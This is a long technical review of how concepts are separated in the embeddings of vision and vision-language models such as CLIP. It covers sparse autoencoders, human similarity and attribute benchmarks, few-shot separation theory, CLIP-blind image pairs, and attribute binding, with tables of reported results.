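A sparse autoencoder can make a concept shared by pictures and captions look specific to one of them, because it keeps only the strongest few features for each input. Suppose a "dog" direction scores 0.30 for dog pictures and 0.20 for captions about dogs, and the cut-off is 0.25. The feature then activates only for pictures and has a modality score of 1, even though the caption embeddings also have a component in its direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe this effect and look for pairs of features that connect the two media, such as a picture feature for surfboards and several caption features about surfing. Their bridge score is high when two features point in similar directions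 and are often active for a picture and its caption.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* assumes that a shared feature should be equally strong, on average, for images and texts. It trains autoencoders with a small added reward for activating the same features on a picture and its caption. With this reward, most features in CLIP, SigLIP and related models responded to both media, and the autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings almost as accurately as before. The shared features represented colours, objects and actions. Features specific to one medium often captured peculiarities such as badly cropped pictures or patterns of names in captions.

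The autoencoder is rewarded for finding shared features, so it is not surprising that it finds them. Tests on artificial data make the finding more credible. The reward made no difference to the result when the features differed between the media, but when they were shared, it raised the accuracy with which the autoencoder recovered their use from 0.29 to 0.52, which is still far from complete.

Removing the single-medium features nearly closed the modality gap, and in five of the six models it changed recall in matching images with texts by no more than 0.021. The paper concludes that these features are not needed for matching, but this conclusion is less secure for the smaller CLIP model, where recall changed by 0.125.

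The same embeddings can therefore appear to consist mostly of separate features or mostly of shared ones, depending on how the researcher trains the autoencoder. If an ordinary autoencoder finds no shared "cat" feature, that is weak evidence that the model lacks a unified concept of cats. Finding a shared feature is better evidence that the model has one, because a purely visual cause such as cropping becomes unlikely. However, the feature might still track something that tends to accompany the concept. Contrastive training draws the embedding of "cow" toward pictures of fields, so a feature for grass might respond to both the word and the pictures.

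### The odd-one-out task

A model with human-like concepts should place the embeddings of two things closer together the more alike people judge them to be. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most. To get a model's answer, researchers find the two pictures whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity and count the third as the odd one out. If the cosine is 0.6 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and car, and 0.3 for dog and car, the model's answer is the car.

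The THINGS collection contains pictures of 1,854 kinds of object and more than 4.7 million human answers to this task. A model that guesses at random agrees with people a third of the time. People agree with one another 67.2% of the time, which sets a practical ceiling for models.

In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) compared agreement on this task with the graph convexity of 27 broad categories in THINGS. They tested three image models, each in two sizes, before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels. The table gives the last-layer results in percent.

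| Model | Convexity, before → after | Agreement with people, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5 → 72.5 | 34.7 → 41.3 |
| ViT large | 58.7 → 68.3 | 34.5 → 44.5 |
| BEiT base | 20.5 → 64.8 | 37.0 → 38.3 |
| BEiT large | 20.2 → 71.7 | 37.0 → 36.3 |
| data2vec base | 40.2 → 66.3 | 41.2 → 33.8 |
| data2vec large | 57.7 → 71.8 | 41.8 → 35.4 |

Fine-tuning made the categories more convex in every model, but agreement with people rose in three and fell in three. Agreement for the base version of data2vec ended up close to chance. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that a model can classify objects without preserving the similarities between categories. If each category collapsed to a point and all the points were equally far apart, the distances would give no basis for picking the car as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a car.

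Convexity and agreement rose together over the first half of each model, and agreement peaked around the middle. In the late layers of the fine-tuned models, the two were strongly negatively correlated. A researcher who looked only at the last layer could therefore underestimate how human-like a model's arrangement of concepts is.

Dorszewski and colleagues also tried the reverse, fitting a linear transformation of the embeddings to the human answers. In the last layer of the models without fine-tuning, agreement with those answers rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points and convexity by 3.1, although convexity fell slightly in the large ViT. Aligning the geometry with human answers therefore tends to make categories slightly more convex, but increasing convexity does not reliably improve the alignment.

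The task includes only one picture of each kind of object, so it cannot show how far the region for "cat" extends, such as whether it would include a sketch of a cat. Like the test of whether CLIP's embeddings follow the WordNet hierarchy, it tests how concepts relate to each other more than where the boundary of any one concept lies.

### Attributes that people list

Similarity judgements do not show why two things seem alike. Psychologists also ask people to list a concept's properties, such as that a rose is red, smells sweet and is a flower. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, tested whether linear probes could predict 278 such attributes from embeddings of the THINGS objects. For image encoders, they averaged the embeddings of each object's pictures. For text models, they used the object's name, alone for older models such as GloVe and within ten sentences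 for language models such as Gemma. They trained one probe per attribute and tested it on objects excluded from its training data.

They scored the probes with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the objects that have an attribute, with few false positives. They then subtracted the score expected from guessing. In a second test, the probes predicted how strongly people associated 155 of the objects with attributes such as brightness or pain, on a seven-level scale. The table shows a selection of the encoders.

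| Encoder | Trained on | Attributes (F1 above guessing) | Typical error in predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, random weights | nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 |
| ViT-MAE | images | 35.6 | 0.94 |
| Swin-V2 | images | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| CLIP, image encoder | images and captions | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| SigLIP, image encoder | images and captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| GloVe | text | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | text | 49.8 | 0.67 |

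Swin-V2 learned without captions or labels, yet the attributes people assign to objects could be decoded from it almost as well as from CLIP. Image encoders also did well on attributes that a picture doesn't directly show, such as an object's function or general knowledge about it. Captions therefore help, but even without them a model can arrange objects in a way that reflects many human distinctions.

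Broad categories explain part of this success. Everything that tastes good is food, and food is easy to recognise in pictures, so a probe could do well on "tastes good" by learning to detect food. Oneata and colleagues found that probes did better on attributes that mostly belong to one broad category, with a correlation of 0.59 for CLIP's image encoder. The human attribute data used to test the probes is also partly artificial. People leave out obvious properties when they describe objects (the original data listed teeth for tigers but not for cats), so the researchers had GPT-4o decide which attributes applied to each object. This increased the number of objects labelled as tasting good from 28 to 335.

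Cats and dogs are in the same broad category and share most of their attributes, so a high average score does not show that a model tells them apart the way people do. The study also dropped attributes that people had listed for fewer than five concepts, and these attributes often distinguish one animal from another.

### Clusters that follow a different concept

A model's clusters can be meaningful without matching the researcher's labels. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ConceptARC at Scale*, using puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows three example grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to new grids. They generated 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "count". An independent annotator recognised the intended concept in 96.75% of the puzzles.

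Puzzles about the same concept can require different actions. One "inside and outside" puzzle might require recolouring the objects within a rectangle, and another might require removing them. A puzzle that requires recolouring the objects above a line shares its action with the first puzzle but belongs to "above and below". The researchers could therefore test whether a model's embeddings group puzzles by concept, by action, by the layout of the grid or by the rule for selecting objects.

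They took the embeddings from Qwen3.5-27B, a language model that received the grids as text, after it had read all three examples. They did this with eight sets of examples for each puzzle and averaged the results. For each kind of label, they then calculated how often a puzzle was closer to one with the same label than to one with a different label, where 50% means no separation. They did the same for VARC, a much smaller network that processes the grids as images and learns one embedding for each puzzle.

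| Puzzles grouped by | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 (%) | VARC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4 | 86.2 |
| Intended concept | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Layout | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Selection rule | 57.7 | 54.8 |

Both models separated the puzzles by action more clearly than by concept. The visual similarity of the grids does not explain this. When Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles with similar layouts, colours and amounts of change, separation by action in Qwen fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. Separation by action based on measurements of these visual properties alone was about 60%.

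The figure for concepts may even be too high, because half of the 16 concepts, including "copy" and "count", are kinds of action. However, the intended concepts do appear on a smaller scale. In a plot of VARC's embeddings, puzzles that involve extending the edges of objects form one cluster, and within it the puzzles about objects inside a region lie apart from those about objects outside. Someone who looked only for the main clusters could miss a concept that the network represents as a subcluster.

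VARC separated both actions and concepts more clearly than Qwen but solved only 17.6% of the test grids, compared with 63.5% for Qwen. The two kinds of embedding are too different for a strict comparison, but the result is a reason not to rank models by how neatly their embeddings cluster. Mondorf and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they did not alter the embeddings to see whether the answers changed.

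The same problem can arise with photographs. A model might group pets by whether they are sitting or running, then separate cats from dogs within each group. The overall distance between cats and dogs would then be small compared with the spread within each species, even though the model represented both animals.

### Concepts without sharp edges

All these criteria are easier to apply when a gap separates two concepts, but many human concepts have no gap between them. Red shades into orange, and a pickup resembles both a car and a truck. In Gärdenfors's account, assigning things to the nearest prototype divides the space into adjoining regions, and the space near a boundary need not be empty.

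Suppose a model places shades evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and people call the lower half red and the upper half orange. The average distance is 0.5 between a red and an orange shade and about 0.17 between two shades with the same name, so the separation ratio is 3. Graph convexity is perfect, but Mikriukov and colleagues' pairwise separation, which depends on the closest pair, is almost 0. The models that Savietto and colleagues studied also arranged hues continuously, and a sharp break between red and orange would have made them less like people.

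The low separation among cars, trucks and buses in vision models may therefore be partly correct. The same could be true of the hateful tweets, since people often disagree about what counts as hateful. This needs checking, because a model that has not learned a distinction also produces overlapping clusters.

To tell the two cases apart, researchers could ask many people whether each vehicle is a truck and compare the share who say yes with the vehicle's position between the "car" and "truck" centroids. If the model has learned the graded concept, the vehicles that divide opinion should lie in the middle and the clear cases at the ends. If it has learned nothing, the positions should be unrelated to people's answers. Oneata and colleagues came closest to such a test, but the ratings they used measure how strongly an object has an attribute, not how well it fits a category.

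A sharp gap can also come from the collection. If the researcher leaves out pickups and vans, cars and trucks will look more distinct than they would among all the vehicles on a road. Each criterion therefore excludes some explanations of a cluster and leaves others standing:

| Criterion | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | A category made of scattered pieces with other things in between | Categories that are too narrow, such as saddled camels; convexity that the last layer guarantees |
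| Features shared by images and words | Purely pictorial causes, such as cropping | Things that often accompany the concept, such as grass with cows; effects of the autoencoder's training |
| Agreement on the odd one out | An arrangement of concepts unlike the one people perceive | Where the boundary of each concept lies |
| Human-listed attributes | Clusters unrelated to the properties people associate with things | Whether the model distinguishes concepts within a broad category, such as cats and dogs |
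| Match with the intended concept | A better fit with one of the other labels tested | Labels that nobody has tested |

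## Whether separated concepts are used correctly

A cluster could meet every criterion in this table even though the model misapplies the concept. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to measure both separation and performance. Separation predicts how accurately a simple rule can sort new pictures into categories better than it predicts whether a model can match each colour in a scene to the right object, or whether it treats three dots and three fingers as the same number.

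### Learning a category from a few pictures

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) derived a formula that links separation to accuracy. They used ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories, and tested it on 1,000 categories it had not seen, such as coatis and numbats. They applied the nearest-centroid rule to each pair of new categories. The rule was right 98.6% of the time on average when the centroids were computed from five training pictures per category, and 92.0% of the time with one picture. On raw pixels, or on the embeddings of an untrained network, it was right only about 50 to 65% of the time.

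Suppose the rule has m training pictures of each of two concepts, A and B. The theory predicts that the share of A's pictures wrongly assigned to B is H(SNR), where H(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies above z standard deviations. SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio, and its largest terms are

$$\mathrm{SNR}_A = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 + \left(R_B^2/R_A^2 - 1\right)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_A\, m} + \dfrac{\lVert \Delta \cdot U_B \rVert^2}{m} + \lVert \Delta \cdot U_A \rVert^2}}$$

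$R_A$ and $R_B$ measure how far each concept's examples spread around their centroid. $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the two centroids, divided by $R_A^2$. $D_A$ is the number of dimensions along which A's examples vary appreciably. The last two terms under the root grow when the concepts vary along the line joining their centroids.

For example, suppose A and B have the same spread, $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$ is 0.2, and neither concept varies along the line between the centroids. The separation ratio, in squared distances, is then 1.1. With five training pictures of each concept, the formula gives an error of 1.3% if the examples vary in 100 dimensions, but 13% if they vary in only 25. The rule can therefore fail ten times as often for one pair of concepts as for another with the same separation ratio. Extra dimensions lower the error because the chance differences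 between a test picture and the training pictures tend to average out.

The formula also explains why errors can be more common for one concept than for the other. With one training picture each, the rule correctly assigned 87% of the pictures of prairie gentians but only 44% of those of plumbagos, another flower. If A's examples spread more widely than B's, a centroid computed from a few of them is less accurate, and many of A's pictures are closer to B's centroid. The distance between two centroids can't capture this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

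Adding training pictures shrinks every term that contains m. The last term under the root remains, so if A varies along the line between the centroids, the rule keeps making errors no matter how many examples it has. A better-placed boundary might still separate the two concepts perfectly.

Sorscher and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the measured errors, both in image classifiers and in recordings of 168 neurons from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applied the same theory to rules that relate objects and also predicted a network's errors accurately. According to *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, the distance between centroids accounts for most of the variation in accuracy between areas of the human visual cortex, but the number of dimensions accounts for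 more of the variation between layers in most artificial networks.

This is the best evidence that geometry matters for the use of concepts, but the use is modest. The researchers added the sorting rule themselves, and it only distinguished two categories. Of the three abilities introduced at the start, the formula predicts discrimination.

### Pictures that CLIP barely separates

If a model needs separation to discriminate, it should fail on things that its encoder places almost at the same point. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested this with "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, the image encoder that learns without captions. The researchers searched two large image collections for such pairs. For each of 150 pairs, they wrote a simple question about a visible difference, such as whether a dog was facing left or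 right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the generative models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people. These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do in 2026.

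The researchers sorted the differences into nine kinds, such as orientation, number and viewpoint, and measured how well CLIP matched pictures with descriptions for each kind. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which are built on CLIP's encoder, tended to fail on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Larger encoders of CLIP's type did better on only two kinds, colour and the state of an object. The best of the ten encoders tested got 39.3% of the pairs right.

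To test whether the encoder was the cause, the researchers mixed DINOv2's output into a model based on LLaVA. The model's answers about the pairs improved as the share of DINOv2 rose to about 75%, but it became worse at following instructions. The test favours DINOv2 because the researchers had selected pairs that it separates. Still, changing the encoder changed the answers, which is stronger evidence of a causal role than a correlation would be.

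The pairs therefore support a limited version of the claim that separation is necessary, which is that a language model can't recover a difference its encoder has lost. A cosine of 0.95 doesn't prove that the difference is lost, since a small remaining difference may be enough to tell the pictures apart. A generative model also receives many vectors for each picture, and those for particular regions can differ even when the overall embeddings are similar. A wrong answer may also come from the language model, which can fail to use distinctions that the encoder preserves, as Fu and colleagues showed.

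### Scenes with the same parts

All these tests ask about one thing at a time. In a scene with several objects, a model can represent every concept clearly and still combine them wrongly. Suppose a model represents a scene by adding up the embeddings of its parts. Then

$$v_{red} + v_{cube} + v_{blue} + v_{sphere} = v_{blue} + v_{cube} + v_{red} + v_{sphere}$$

If a scene's embedding is the sum of the directions for its concepts, a red cube and a blue sphere have the same embedding as a blue cube and a red sphere, because the order of addition makes no difference. Suppose the four concepts are the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Any two of them have a cosine distance of 1, but both scenes have the embedding (1, 1, 1, 1). Moving the concepts further apart changes this embedding, but it remains the same for both scenes.

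Such a model could detect red, blue, cubes and spheres without error, yet nothing in its embeddings would indicate which object was red.

### The argument that CLIP cannot bind

Kang and colleagues argue that every CLIP-type model has this problem. They say an ideal model's embeddings should represent the basic content of pictures and texts, the binding of properties to objects, spatial relations, and negation. They claim to prove that embeddings that represent basic content cannot represent any of the other three.

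The proof about binding starts with a picture of two objects, such as a car and a ball. The picture's embedding should be similar to the embeddings of "car" and "ball" and dissimilar to those of all other objects. Kang and colleagues look for the point that maximises the first two similarities minus the sum of all the others. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out, this point lies in the direction of the sum of the "car" and "ball" embeddings.

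The next step adds colours. A red car should stay close to other cars, so its embedding is that of a car with a small shift toward the word "red". If i(x) is the image embedding of object x, t(a) the text embedding of property a, and δ and p are small numbers, then

$$i(x_a) = (1 - \delta)\, i(x) + p\, t(a)$$

If "red" is no more closely associated with cars than with balls, the shift toward "red" is the same for both. The embedding of a red car and a black ball is therefore the sum of "car", "ball", a shift toward "red" and a shift toward "black". A black car and a red ball give the same sum.

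The argument proves that sums cannot represent binding, but its first step does not prove that the embeddings have to be sums. A picture only has to be more similar to the objects it contains than to others, and many points satisfy this, not just the one that maximises the score. In the example with the cube and the sphere, one could add a fifth coordinate that is 0 for each single word, 0.3 for the scene with the red cube and −0.3 for the scene with the blue cube. It would not affect which single words fit the picture best. But if captions had it too, a picture would have a cosine of 1 with its own caption and 0.96 with the swapped one.

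In practice, two versions of CLIP scored 22.2% and 20.2% on a binding test with simple coloured shapes, below the 25% expected from guessing. Kang and colleagues raised the lower score to 39.9% by keeping a separate vector for every word and image patch and training a small network on the table of similarities between them. They did not change CLIP's encoders, so the word and patch vectors must contain information that the usual comparison of two overall embeddings does not use. Kang and colleagues also claim that retraining CLIP or transforming its overall embeddings cannot solve the problem, and two later studies tested that claim.

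### Binding within one medium

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP's overall embeddings contain binding. They used artificial scenes with two objects, either coloured shapes (CLEVR) or animals with various properties (PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE). In the usual cross-modal test, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the properties swapped. For the uni-modal test, they trained a linear probe for each object to predict its property, such as the colour of the cube, from the image embedding alone or the text embedding alone. They tested the probes on combinations absent from the probes' training data.

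| Scenes | Choosing the right caption (chance 0.50) | Probe on images | Probe on texts | Chance for probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

CLIP performed close to chance at matching images with captions, although probes could recover the correct answer from either the image or the text embedding. Of the three datasets, PUG:SPARE provides the most convincing evidence, because in PUG:SPAR certain properties always appear on the left and others on the right, which gives a probe a shortcut.

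Both results can be true. Suppose that, in the earlier example, images encode the binding as 0.3 or −0.3 in the fifth coordinate, while captions encode it in a sixth. A probe can read the binding from either. But the cosine multiplies each coordinate of the image by the same coordinate of the caption, so the binding value is always multiplied by zero and both captions get the same score. Moving the captions' sixth coordinate to the fifth place would fix this.

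Koishigarina and colleagues did something similar with real embeddings. They trained a linear transformation of CLIP's text embeddings, using captions with swapped properties as wrong answers, and left both encoders unchanged. The transformation made CLIP clearly better at matching colours and other properties to objects in several collections of photographs. This counts against the claim that no transformation of the overall embeddings can help.

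However, part of a high probe score must come from something other than learned binding. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to recognise the properties in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders should have detected no binding, but they scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for texts.

### A rule for new combinations

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, asked why the two media do not agree. They define binding as the ability to recognise both concepts and objects. A model recognises concepts if every colour and shape in a scene scores higher than every colour and shape that is absent. It recognises objects if every object in the scene scores higher than every absent combination of colour and shape. For example, "red cube" must score higher than "blue cube" when the cube is red.

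Researchers found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is close to a sum of vectors for whole objects. The vector for "red cube" differs from the sum of the vectors for "red" and "cube". Sums of object vectors accounted for 90 to 92% of the variance in text embeddings and 75 to 84% in embeddings of PUG:SPARE images, depending on whether the researchers took the objects' positions into account. When they subtracted one object's vector from the embedding of a CLEVR scene and added another's, the result always matched the scene with the first object replaced by the second.

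Such a sum can represent binding, because "red cube" plus "blue sphere" need not equal "blue cube" plus "red sphere". But the difference is small, since colours and shapes alone accounted for up to 84% of the variance in texts and 71% in images. Like the hard feature in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, binding is therefore easy for a probe to read but contributes little to the distances.

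Some of the separation is present before training. Probes on encoders with random weights identified objects with an accuracy of 0.71 for images and 0.60 for texts, compared with 0.96 and 1.00 for trained CLIP.

The researchers then tested whether CLIP forms its object vectors by a rule. They trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested the networks on objects left out of the training. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right colours and shapes, with over 80% accuracy once the training covered more than 30% of the objects. But for images, they contained the right objects in at most 20% of cases. Two other prediction methods gave similar results.

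This suggests that CLIP has learned something closer to a separate vector for each combination than a general way of combining colours with shapes. Its image and text encoders could then produce matching vectors only for combinations that were common in training. The inference is indirect, because a rule might exist that none of these methods can learn.

Finally, the researchers trained small models with CLIP's design from scratch on artificial scenes and tested them only on objects that were not in the training data. With 400 possible objects, the models recognised new ones reliably after training on about half of the objects. With 2,500 or more, they started to recognise new ones after training on about 30%. With 125,000, performance jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share rose from 30 to 40%. The inputs in the main experiment were lists of symbols, but models that learned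 from pixels gave similar results.

The successful models combined concepts by multiplication as well as addition. As a simple illustration, let "red" and "cube" both be (1, −1) and "blue" and "sphere" both be (1, 1), and multiply the vectors of each object entry by entry:

| Scene | First object | Second object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Blue cube, red sphere | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |

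The sums now differ, and the same rule works for any new combination. The vector symbolic architectures that Piantadosi and colleagues described bind symbols in the same way. Across about 500 models, the ones with embeddings that fitted a rule with multiplication also tended to recognise new objects best. CLIP's embeddings did not fit such a rule.

These results show that models of CLIP's type can bind, at least in artificial scenes with one or two objects. CLIP's design therefore allows binding, and its colours and shapes are clearly separated, so it fails because it lacks a shared way of combining them. Measuring the distance between "red" and "blue" would not reveal this.

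### Three dots and three fingers

A model can also separate two concepts within every kind of picture without treating them as the same concepts across kinds. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, studied this with the numbers two and three in pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. For each kind of picture, they matched images of two with the most similar images of three and subtracted one embedding from the other. If these differences point the same way, the model has a direction that leads from two to three.

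The researchers did this for 46 image encoders and compared the results with differences between random pictures. Within a single kind of picture, all the encoders had a consistent direction from two to three. But when they compared the direction from one kind of picture with the differences in another, agreement was above the random level in only 46.9% of cases.

In an image classifier trained with labels, the cosine was 0.45 to 0.59 within a kind of picture and at most 0.05 between kinds wherever it exceeded the random level. CLIP's cosines were higher, at 0.51 to 0.74 within kinds and 0.08 to 0.29 between them. SigLIP's were higher still, reaching 0.54 between dots and spheres. Captions may help because people use the word "three" for both dots and fingers. Encoders with more consistent directions within each kind of picture also tended to have more similar directions between kinds.

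Results for other concepts varied widely. The direction from "ancient" to "modern" carried over between different things in 81.7% of cases, and the direction from "dry" to "wet" in only 18.3%.

Many of the 46 encoders seem to have one distinction for three dots and another for three fingers, which is discrimination without recognition. A researcher who tested only pictures of dots could conclude that all 46 have the concept "three". However, Sonthalia and colleagues examined the encoders' final embeddings, not the answers of complete models. A language model could learn to attach the word "three" to several unrelated directions and would then name the number correctly, even though the encoder had no single direction for it.

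### Near-synonyms in generated pictures

Researchers can also compare separation with use in image generators, because people can judge whether the pictures express a concept. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) had six generators each produce three pictures for each of 150 abstract Chinese concepts, such as loyalty and freedom. The prompt contained only the word and a request to leave text out of the picture.

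The concepts included 30 pairs of near-synonyms, such as "oath" and "promise". Wang and colleagues measured separation by nearest-centroid accuracy on embeddings of the pictures, holding out one picture at a time. They tested whether the difference between the two words was visible by showing each picture to a vision-language model that had to choose between them. A second model scored how well each picture expressed its concept by answering questions based on dictionary definitions, and a picture passed if it scored at least 0.6 out of 1.

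| Generator | Right by embedding | Right by judge | Pictures that express the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextStep-1.1 | 0.883 | 0.728 | 10.2% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.861 | 0.821 | 90.4% |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 0.717 | 0.761 | 53.6% |
| GLM-Image | 0.650 | 0.839 | 48.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.611 | 0.833 | 79.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.517 | 0.906 | 12.7% |

The two measures of distinctness, separation and the judge's forced-choice score, rank the generators in almost opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.78. NextStep-1.1 produced the most clearly separated pictures, but only about one in ten expressed its concept adequately. Its pictures of two near-synonyms could differ consistently without showing what either word means. Qwen-Image had the lowest separation and the highest score from the judge. Its pictures seldom expressed the concept well either, but a small hint toward one of the two words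 is enough for a correct forced choice.

A generator can also increase separation by producing nearly the same picture of a concept each time, because similar pictures form tight clusters whether or not they are good. GPT-Image-2's three pictures of a concept resembled one another more than any other generator's did, and it repeatedly showed marriage as rings and hearts.

The embeddings came from a separate model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, so the study measured separation between the generators' outputs, not between concepts inside the generators. NextStep-1.1 might separate two concepts internally but fail to draw them, or draw them without separating them internally.

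The samples are also small, with 180 pictures behind each figure for the near-synonyms. The test compared each picture with the average of two others of its own concept and the average of three of its near-synonym. An average of two is less accurate than an average of three, so pictures with no real difference would tend to score below 0.5, and Qwen-Image's 0.517 may reflect slight separation.

The judge may also be wrong, since Wang and colleagues compared its adequacy scores with human ratings of 90 pictures and found a correlation of only 0.362, while the human raters correlated at 0.622 with one another. The negative correlation could also be due to chance, since it comes from only six generators. A safer conclusion is that separation in an embedding model did not reliably indicate whether a picture conveyed the right concept.

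### Whether training on images separates opposites

If separation reflected understanding of what things look and feel like, learning from pictures should move words with opposite meanings apart. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* with 349 sets of sensory words, each containing a word, a synonym and an opposite, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passed if the word's embedding was closer to the synonym's than to the opposite's, which would happen half the time by chance. For most models, the researchers averaged the word's last-layer embedding over three sentences.

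They also asked the models 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. Several of the models were made by training a text-only language model further with images, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after that training.

| Text-only model → version trained with images | Synonym closer than opposite | Questions answered correctly |
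|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna | 57.6 → 58.5 | 38.3 → 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 67.1 → 66.8 | 43.0 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.3 → 63.0 | 49.4 → 51.0 |

Training with images barely changed how well the embeddings separated words. Mistral and Qwen2 each separated one fewer group afterwards. All three models answered slightly more questions correctly, so they gained a little knowledge about the senses without separating the words any better. Before this training, Mistral separated opposites best, but Qwen2 answered the most questions correctly.

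BERT, which learned only from text, had the best separation score, 72.2%. CLIP scored 71.1% and had the best score for visual words, 75.4%. Training with captions may have helped CLIP with visual words, but no text-only version of it exists for comparison.

Low scores on this test are weak evidence of poor understanding. "Small" and "big" both describe size and fit into many of the same sentences, so a model may place them close together even if it distinguishes them perfectly. Yang and colleagues themselves attribute much of the poor performance to the models' reliance on the contexts words occur in, and to words that are rare or look alike. In a generative model, the last layer is also used to predict the next word, so it may not be the best place to look for the meaning of the current one.

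### The four combinations

All four combinations of separation and correct use occur, although the evidence for some is stronger than for others:

| Separation | Correct use | Example | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Yes | Simple rules sort new ImageNet categories with 98.6% accuracy after five pictures of each | The researchers supplied the rule, and it only chose between two categories |
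| Clear | No | CLIP separates colours and shapes but can't match a two-object scene with the right caption | The binding is partly present within each medium |
| Slight | Yes | The networks of Lampinen and colleagues computed the hard feature without error | The networks and tasks were artificial |
| Slight | No | Models from 2023 failed on pairs of pictures that CLIP barely separates | Some of the errors may come from the language model |
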